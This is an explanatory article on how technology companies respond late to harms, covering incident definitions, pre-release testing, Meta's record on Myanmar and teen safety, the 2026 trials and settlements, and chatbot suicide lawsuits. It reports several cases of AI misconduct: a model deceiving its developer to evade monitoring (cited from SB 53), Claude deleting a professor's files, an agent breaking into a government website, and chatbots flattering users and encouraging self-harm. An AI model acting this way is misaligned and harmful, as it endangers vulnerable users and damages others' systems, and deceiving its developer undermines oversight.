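# Late responses by technology companies to emerging harms, and safety testing before release

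## What counts as a late response, and what is safety testing before release?

When a technology product hurts people, the company that makes it has to find out, decide what to do, tell those concerned and repair the product. A response is late when any of these steps takes longer than the danger or the law allows. In safety testing before release, or pre-release testing, the company or an outside tester checks a model or product for dangerous behaviour before the public can use it. Both subjects concern social media platforms, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Scale makes timing matter, because a fault that affects one user in ten thousand still reaches ten thousand people when the product has a hundred million users.

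### Harm, incident and near miss

Perset and Aranda (2024) compared more than 30 existing frameworks and laws to write *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The harms they list are damage to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of the laws that protect them; and damage to property, communities or the environment. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one. They count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards.

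The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, uses a different threshold and counts some near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot senses the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. Incidents are "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether each claim is true.

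European Union law has a term only for grave incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

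The same event can therefore be classified in three ways. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops a person from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. Their AI Incident Database would list this as an incident. The OECD's definitions make it a hazard, and under the AI Act it is not a serious incident. The two public collections also treat forecasts differently. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a website that gathers such events from the news, listed as a hazard a German official's prediction that AI would eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to leave forecasts out. Their database also classes the discovery that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning software as only an "issue", because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

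The totals differ accordingly. RadarFirst's *Turning AI Harms into Operational Risk* (2026), a software vendor's paper that cites Stanford University's AI Index, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% on 2024. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two averages for new entries, around 10 a day and around 30 a day. Even the lower average comes to about 3,650 a year, ten times the database's figure. Definitions explain only part of the gap, because the methods also differ. Human editors build the database from submitted reports, while language models sort the OECD's news feed. Neither total measures how often AI products hurt people, because both depend on publicity and may miss a harm that a company settles quietly with one family.

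If a company's definition covers only completed harms, its staff will have no records until somebody is hurt. If they also log near misses, they may get a warning earlier. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. California's law SB 53 goes some way towards this by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report certain events in which nobody was harmed. One such event is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that markedly raises the risk of catastrophe.

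### The timeline of a response and its four delays

A response has six moments: the harm begins; a first sign of it reaches the company, perhaps as a complaint, an automatic alert or a worried employee's message; someone with the authority to act decides to do so; the company tells the people affected or the authorities; the public learns what happened; and a fix works. The order can vary, and sometimes the public knows before the company does. Cybersecurity teams have long divided their work in a similar way. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in a talk abstract published by the US standards agency NIST (2026), describes a proven four-phase cycle that includes preparation, detection and analysis, and containment, but he warns that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans.

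An invented case illustrates the intervals. On 1 March a company updates its homework chatbot, and the new version starts giving some teenagers dangerous dieting advice. A mother complains to the company's support inbox on 10 May. On 17 May a safety employee reads the chat, reproduces the behaviour and confirms that the harm is real. Managers decide on 31 May to change the product. They introduce a filter on 3 June, but users still get the same advice by rewording the question. A second filter, introduced on 14 June, works. The company writes to the affected families and the regulator on 15 August, and a newspaper publishes the story on 1 September.

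| Delay | Runs from | Runs to | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Start of the harm | First sign inside the company | 1 March to 10 May: 70 days |
| Decision delay | First sign | Decision to act | 10 May to 31 May: 21 days |
| Notification delay | Company recognises the harm | Company tells those affected or the authorities | 17 May to 15 August: 90 days |
| Remedy delay | Decision to act | A fix that works | 31 May to 14 June: 14 days |

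The detection, decision and remedy delays follow one another, so the product went on doing harm for 70 + 21 + 14 = 105 days. The notification delay overlaps with them and isn't added to the total, but it matters too, because parents who had heard in May could have taken the chatbot away from their children, or sought medical help, weeks before the fix arrived.

A single figure for how long the company took does not show these separate delays. The company in the example could truthfully say that it repaired the product within two weeks of deciding to, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that families waited five and a half months for a letter. Another company may detect a danger on the first day, fix it on the second and never tell anyone, which leaves three short delays and a notification delay that has not ended. A third may act within hours of learning about a harm that had already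 run for months, in which case any fault lies in how it monitored its product. Different delays also need different remedies, since better monitoring does not help when managers leave a warning unanswered.

Real cases rarely have such clear dates. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the change by 29 April, about a week later, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. A response can take a week because the company noticed the problem late or because it noticed early and acted slowly, and only internal records can show which happened.

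The start of a harm can be just as hard to date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, in a long-running episode, the date of the first known harm. If neither is available, editors use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report. A detection delay calculated from such a fallback date will be too short, perhaps by years. The European Commission's reporting form asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has defined the "end", which could be the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped.

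People also disagree about what counts as a first sign. An unread complaint in a support inbox has reached the company, even if no manager knows of it, and companies accused of ignoring a warning often reply that it was one message among thousands. Counting the delay from the complaint measures how the organisation performed, not what any one person knew. Sometimes the sign comes before the harm, as when an employee spots the danger in a test. The detection delay is then zero, and the decision delay starts with that warning.

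### Testing before release and watching after it

Pre-release testing is meant to reveal possible harms before they occur. Testers may put fixed sets of questions to a model, or try out the finished product as customers would.

In red-teaming, people or programs test a system by trying to make it behave harmfully, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, describes red-teaming as a "time-bound evaluation" of an AI system's risks. The time limit is one reason red-teaming cannot find everything. Dai and colleagues write that developers usually recruit red-teamers from predefined groups, not from everyone the product will affect.

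A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is often the main source outsiders have for what the developer checked before release.

Monitoring after release means watching a product in use for signs of harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers: filters that screen messages as they pass, slower programs that re-examine the suspicious ones, and periodic reviews of stored logs. User reports catch some of the problems these layers miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that only six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems, although companies may do more than they publish.

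In a limited release, a company gives a product to a small or selected group first, and to others later or never. The company may respond to harms just as late as in a full release, but fewer people are exposed to them in the meantime. The EU's AI Act allows a related arrangement, "testing in real-world conditions", in which people who have given informed consent try a system for a limited time outside the laboratory. Such a trial does not count as putting the system on the market if the company meets the Act's conditions.

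### What a platform, a chatbot and an agent let a company see

A social media platform mostly carries what its users write and film, while its software decides who sees what. Harm can come from the posts, from strangers who make contact through the service, or from the recommendations, as when a feed keeps offering diet videos to a girl with an eating disorder. The company can track every view and click and compare millions of accounts, but it cannot see lost sleep or a worsening mood, which have many causes besides the feed. Its first sign of harm may be a pattern in survey data rather than an identifiable victim, so people can more easily dispute whether the harm is real than they could after a crash or a burn.

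A chatbot composes the words or pictures itself, usually for one person in private, so the harm can come from the answer, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of a delusion, or from what the user does with it. TIME cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update. The women and children in such pictures may never have used Grok. A chatbot company often holds a full transcript, so it can know far more about its users' state of mind than a platform does. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has a system called Clio that groups conversations by topic to reveal unexpected uses. But a transcript stops when the user closes the window, and it seldom shows whether somebody actually gave up a medicine. Outside complaints do not reliably make up for that. News of the ChatGPT fault of April 2025 spread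 quickly online because the fault affected nearly every user and made for funny or alarming screenshots, but Dai and colleagues warn that a failure affecting a small group may never attract such attention.

An AI agent can delete files, send messages or enter other computer systems, so the damage may be complete before anyone reads its output. Two entries in the OECD's monitor for November 2026 show the range of harm. In one, Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task, though he later recovered them. In the other, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health department website in June. An agent's developer can log each command it issues, which makes the sequence of events easier to reconstruct than the effects of a news feed, but the consequences appear on someone else's machine.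 Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the developers who build on a model, none of whom can see all of them. The owner of the damaged system may be the first to notice, and may not know whose agent was responsible.

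## How did social media companies respond to the harms they were warned of?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best-documented record of any social media company because leaks, hearings and lawsuits have made thousands of its internal documents public. In several cases, outsiders can date the first warning to within a month and so estimate how long the company took to act.

### Myanmar, 2013 to 2018

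In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, met a Facebook vice-president, Elliot Schrage, to warn him about hate speech on the service in Myanmar. Much of it was aimed at the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018), by Steve Stecklow of Reuters, describes this and later warnings. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In May 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the service could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Stecklow found that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese at the start of 2015.

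The Myanmar army's campaign of August 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. In March 2018, the chair of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. In an April 2018 interview, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, said the company's systems had caught messages meant to incite Buddhists and Muslims against each other. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had found and reported the messages themselves, after the messages had circulated for days. Zuckerberg apologised to them.

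On 15 August 2018 Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate" in Myanmar. Twelve days later, when the UN mission published its main findings, the company removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, which together had almost 12 million followers, and banned the army's commander-in-chief. By November it had hired 99 Burmese speakers to review posts. It had earlier taken smaller steps, such as translating its rules into Burmese in 2015 and removing an extremist monk's page in January 2018. Four years and nine months passed between Callan's meeting and the ban on the commander-in-chief, and nearly all of that time was decision delay.

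It is harder to say how much of the violence Facebook caused. The UN mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective", but it also asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real attacks, since the army had its own reasons and means. Facebook's fixes were also incomplete. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved them all, though the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. Meta replied that it had built a dedicated team of Burmese speakers and banned the army from its services.

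### Zuckerberg's apologies

Zuckerberg has apologised in public since Facebook's early years. In September 2006 users protested against the News Feed, which showed each person's activity to all of their friends. Within three days he wrote that "we really messed this one up" and added privacy controls. In November 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, which showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. He apologised a month later and let users switch it off.

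Facebook took much longer to respond to the Cambridge Analytica affair. In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. Facebook removed the quiz app and asked for assurances that the data had been deleted, but it did not tell the users. It began notifying them, up to 87 million people, about 28 months later, in April 2018, after new press reports. "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry," Zuckerberg told the Senate that month. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that for more than two years Facebook had told investors that user data might be misused when it knew that this had already happened. Facebook paid $100 million without admitting or denying the charge, and a further $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission. Users could not tell from their own accounts that a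 consultancy held their data, although they had been able to see the faults of the News Feed and Beacon when they logged in.

On 31 January 2024, at a Senate hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologise to the families sitting behind him, some holding photographs of children who had died. Zuckerberg stood, turned to them and said, "I'm sorry for everything you have all been through." He did not say that Meta was at fault. In his opening statement, he had told the senators that existing research had not shown that social media worsens young people's mental health. That September, he said on the podcast *Acquired* that the company had in the past accepted blame for things it was not responsible for.

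### Instagram's research on teenagers

Instagram's researchers had been asking teenagers about their mental health since at least 2019. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied their slides, and Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman published the findings in *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 as *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls*. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another showed that, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram.

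Pratiti Raychoudhury, then the company's head of research, objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). She wrote that some of the work was based on only 40 teenagers and was meant to guide product design. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. For 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. About 1% of all the teenagers surveyed reported suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

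The samples were modest. The main 2019 survey reached about 2,500 teenagers in the United States and Britain, and Anya Kamenetz of NPR, the US public radio network, reported in October 2021 that the best-known body image result came from about 150 girls. The teenagers were also reporting what they believed the cause was, and they may be wrong. These are good reasons not to treat the slides as a measurement of how many girls Instagram harms, but they do less to defend the company's public statements. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that social apps could have positive effects on mental health, and in May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal research that August, the company sent a six-page letter that left out the studies.

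In 2021, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, helped to set up a larger survey, which about 238,000 Instagram users answered. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the service in the past week. Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021 and, unhappy with the response, took them to the Senate in November 2023. Meta answered that surveys of what users perceive and counts of posts that break its rules measure different things. That is true, but the counts miss unwanted messages that break no rule and can still frighten a 14-year-old.

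Former employees and plaintiffs also accuse Meta of suppressing research. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, a 2020 company study called Project Mercury found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the method was flawed because participants who already thought Facebook was bad for them expected to feel better without it. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had restricted or erased evidence about children's experiences in virtual reality. Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such topics since 2022. At trial in August 2026, Meta faced a similar dispute over documents showing that lawyers had changed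 a report on teen safety. KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* reports that Mosseri denied a cover-up, testifying, "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything."

### Does social media cause mental illness in teenagers?

Depression and self-harm among American teenagers rose after about 2012, when smartphones and Instagram were spreading. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that the phones and apps are the main cause. Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that hundreds of studies had found small and mixed associations. She added that where a link appears over time, it often runs from existing distress to heavier use.

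Surveys provide only weak evidence of a large effect on adolescents' well-being. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that screen use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

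Studies better able to show cause and effect find larger effects, though still small ones. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different dates between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 of a standard deviation after it arrived. Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group of adults to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved by 0.09 of a standard deviation, about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, so they may have measured withdrawal symptoms. They also argue that taking one teenager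 off Instagram does not show what would happen if the whole class left, because the one who leaves alone also loses touch with friends. That objection is reasonable, but it also means that the usual experiments cannot confirm Haidt's theory.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Some harms, such as strangers soliciting children for sex, do not depend on this dispute, and neither does the question of disclosure. A company that assures parents its product is safe while its own surveys suggest otherwise may mislead them, even if the surveys later prove wrong. But proof that Meta withheld a study would not show that Instagram causes depression. Project Mercury illustrates both points, since its unpublished result was close to what Allcott and colleagues had already published.

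### The safety tools and their tests

After the leak, Instagram paused its plan for a version for children under 13. It added "Take a Break" reminders in December 2021 and parental supervision in March 2022. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default, limit who can send messages and filter sensitive content. TIME reported in November 2025 on a filing in which plaintiffs alleged that in 2019 Meta's researchers had recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default. Instagram did this for new accounts of under-16s in July 2021 but for all teenagers only with Teen Accounts, a delay of about five years if the allegation is right. Meta said the filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

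The most detailed outside test came from Béjar, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University, and child-safety groups including the Molly Rose Foundation. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), they listed 53 safety features that Meta had announced and were able to test 47. They created accounts for invented teenagers and adults, then tried what a curious child or a predatory adult might try. They rated 30 features (64%) as ineffective or no longer available and 9 (19%) as useful but limited. Only 8 (17%) worked as Meta had described. Reuters repeated some of the tests and found that a teenager's account could not search for "skinny thighs" but could search for "skinnythighs".

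Meta replied that the report misrepresented how its tools work. It said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Earlier in 2025, it had reported that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. Meta's claims concern the average teenager, while the testers checked whether someone determined could get past each safeguard, so both accounts may be accurate. Béjar and the campaign groups are long-standing critics of Meta, and a count of 47 features weights trivial and important ones equally. Still, they described their tests in enough detail for a news agency to repeat some of them.

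Reuters reported in October 2025 on an internal Meta study in which researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then looked at what Instagram had shown them over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, posts focused on body shape or disordered eating made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's existing filters had missed 98.5% of the content the researchers considered sensitive. The researchers could not tell whether the posts caused the bad feelings or whether unhappy teenagers sought them out. Meta said the study showed its commitment to improving the product.

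### The trials of 2026

New Mexico was the first state to put these questions to a jury. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the state based its case on Meta's own conduct and design choices. Its lawyers argued that the company's assurances about teen safety contradicted research it had kept secret, and the jury found that conduct unfair under the state's consumer law, according to MLex, a legal news service. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and set the penalty at the maximum of $5,000 each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The state had asked for about $2.2 billion, and one juror told DW, the German broadcaster, that the jury had compromised. Meta said that it worked hard to keep people safe and would appeal.

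In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the second phase of the case without a jury, ruled that Meta had created a "public nuisance", meaning a harm to the community. The local news site Source NM reported that he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, and to change its products. Meta said it would appeal that ruling too, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the process to take "months, if not years". The two sums total $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Fortune (2026) put at about $60 billion.

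A separate New Mexico case concerned what Facebook had told its users about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. In September a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, including about its investigation of outside apps after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Because each statement reached many people, the jury counted 43,899,720 violations, which would have cost Meta about $219 billion at $5,000 each. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Judge Francis Mathew reduced this on 21 October to $25 billion, growing by 15% a year until Meta pays. Meta had argued that the $40 billion requested by the state would drive legitimate businesses out of New Mexico, and it expects to win on appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).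 Lawyers consulted by Knauth and Jones (2026) for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* think Meta has a strong case for a reduction, so the final sum may be far smaller.

The Los Angeles trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps to value many similar claims. In March 2026 the jury awarded a young woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). Because the verdict concerned harm to one plaintiff, it cannot settle what social media does to teenagers in general.

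The largest case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. It grew out of an investigation that states began after the press reports of 2021, and 29 states sued in October 2023. They accused Meta of designing its platforms to addict children, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused in June to dismiss the claims because the facts about deception, design and Meta's knowledge were in dispute. Béjar testified that Meta had consistently put profit before safety. The states also showed jurors a slide from a 2023 presentation about responding to regulation, which read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, the Instagram design director who had co-written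 the presentation, said he did not remember writing it. The two sides settled when Mosseri had only begun to defend Meta's record and before Zuckerberg had appeared, so the jury did not rule on what the company knew.

### The settlement with 47 states

Gonzalez Rogers received the agreement at six in the morning on 26 August and approved it that day. According to the Daily Journal, she asked how teenagers might get around the controls and what would happen to those whose parents cannot or will not supervise them, but she declined to prolong the litigation "for a tweak". The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta admits no wrongdoing.

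Published totals for Meta's settlement range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payment schedules and found a maximum of about $17.2 billion, of which $12.2 billion is guaranteed and $5 billion is conditional. That total includes $459 million for the states' claims over Cambridge Analytica, more than ten years after Facebook learned of the leak. Meta's figure of about $18 billion probably includes Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

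The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) compares the settlement with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The settlement is a little over 8% of that, or about a month's revenue. Meta will pay over ten years, though, and the guaranteed instalments of about $1.17 billion a year equal roughly two days' revenue each. Meta had warned the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible.

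The limits on teenagers' time, and part of the money, depend on three rivals:

| Term | What Meta has agreed to | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use by under-18s | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram together | 1 hour on each app, 2 hours in total |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the time limits | 5 years | The full 10-year term |
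| Meta's payments | About $12.2 billion | Up to about $17.2 billion, if rivals also meet payment conditions |

The rivals can meet the condition by signing agreements with a state, coming under a law with similar requirements, or adopting the measures voluntarily and passing an independent audit. If any of the three rivals does not meet it, the stricter limits do not apply, and Meta keeps the conditional $5 billion. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". Teenagers move between apps, so a limit on Instagram alone may send some of them to TikTok. But the arrangement also makes protecting Instagram's users depend on companies that were not parties to the case.

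The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *AG Sunday Announces Historic Settlement with Meta* calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap", although a parent can lift it. Messages and videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count towards it. Other measures, several of which appear in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), are:

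- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with some exceptions, such as security alerts;
- pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after 15 minutes without a break;
- hidden "like" counts, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- the option of a feed that shows only accounts the teenager follows, in order of time;
- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content;
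- age checks that must meet set error rates. With a commercial method, for example, Meta may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults after the first year.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff and will report to the state attorneys general. This addresses a weakness that the 2025 tests exposed, since until now Meta has largely decided for itself whether its tools worked. The pauses and the alternative feed are due by late December 2026, most of the other product changes by late February 2027, and the age checks by August 2027. As of early December 2026, there was therefore no evidence of how well the measures work.

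The settlement does not cover private lawsuits. Hundreds of school districts and individuals still have claims before Gonzalez Rogers against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. All four companies settled with Breathitt County in Kentucky, the first district due for trial. The next trial is set for February 2027.

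## How have chatbot makers responded when users came to harm?

Chatbot companies usually keep transcripts, so outsiders can ask more precisely than they could with Instagram what a company was able to see and when. Three cases have clear enough dates to compare. Much of what the public knows about the first two comes from lawsuits, so many of the details are one side's allegations.

### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

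Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets people create characters and chat with them. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida schoolboy, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. She alleged that a bot modelled on a television character had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and deepened his distress, and that the company knew its product was dangerous for children. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders two months earlier.

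In the same week, Character.AI announced a pop-up message that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they write about self-harm. It also added a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that the characters are not people. Almost eight months had passed since Setzer's death. The company has not said when its staff first learned of him or of conversations like his, so it is unclear how much of that time was detection delay. Search engines and social networks had shown similar self-harm messages for years, so Character.AI could have included the pop-up from the start without new research.

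In December 2024, after two Texas families sued, Character.AI gave teenagers a separate model with stricter filters. In March 2025, it offered parents a weekly summary of their child's use. That April, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers.

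The new limit took effect on 24 November 2025, nearly 21 months after Setzer's death. The Kentucky Attorney General, who has sued the company, points out that the limit removed only one feature, and alleges that another, called Stories, still let under-18s set up explicit and romantic scenes between bots.

In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed without deciding whether they were true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle on 7 January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that the companies settled five cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on confidential terms. A Colorado family's suit concerned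 a 13-year-old girl who died in November 2023, three months before Setzer, whose case is the best known. No jury decided whether the bots had contributed to either death.

The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced another suit in August, alleging that the chatbots can cause or worsen addiction, depression and self-harm. In October Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it deals with its debts. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company, which owes more than $50 million, attributed its collapse to high development costs. The lawsuits may have been only part of the cause. A bankruptcy filing normally halts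 private suits against the company, and people with unsettled claims then have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left.

The sale has also put the same children's privacy at risk. Character.AI planned to auction user data on 1 December 2026, including chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). One bidder, a company formed the day before it made its offer, had proposed a $10 million deal with no privacy limits on the buyer. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to protect the data. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the technology and is hiring many of the staff, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

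### The Raine family and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had been using GPT-4o, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the over-flattering update to that model. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT, which their son had first used for homework, became his closest confidant over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI's automatic filters flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, yet nobody at the company intervened.

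On the day of the suit, OpenAI published an article conceding that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. In its formal answer that November, it denied causing the death. It said that Raine had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its protections, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Fortune (2026) also reports that the company denied responsibility.

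The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times over several months and still give dangerous answers in between. The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what Raine would have done without it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Some people in a group that large will die after using ChatGPT whatever it tells them, so the timing of a death alone does not prove that ChatGPT caused it.

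The Raines also allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. In July 2024, before they sued, *The Washington Post* had cited people familiar with the work who said that OpenAI's staff had about a week for the model's safety tests. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

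Even if the tests were too short, longer ones might not have prevented the death. The tests the *Post* described concerned catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Another month of those tests would probably have revealed little about how GPT-4o behaves after months of conversation with a depressed teenager. OpenAI would have needed a different kind of test to discover that.

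### Later suits against OpenAI

Families have since brought many similar claims. Fortune mentions a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to ignore his family before he died by suicide. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued in California state court over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts while its safety systems failed to intervene for 18 months. She also repeats the claim about testing, according to the title of IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Both families are describing the same launch, so her case does not corroborate the Raines' on that point.

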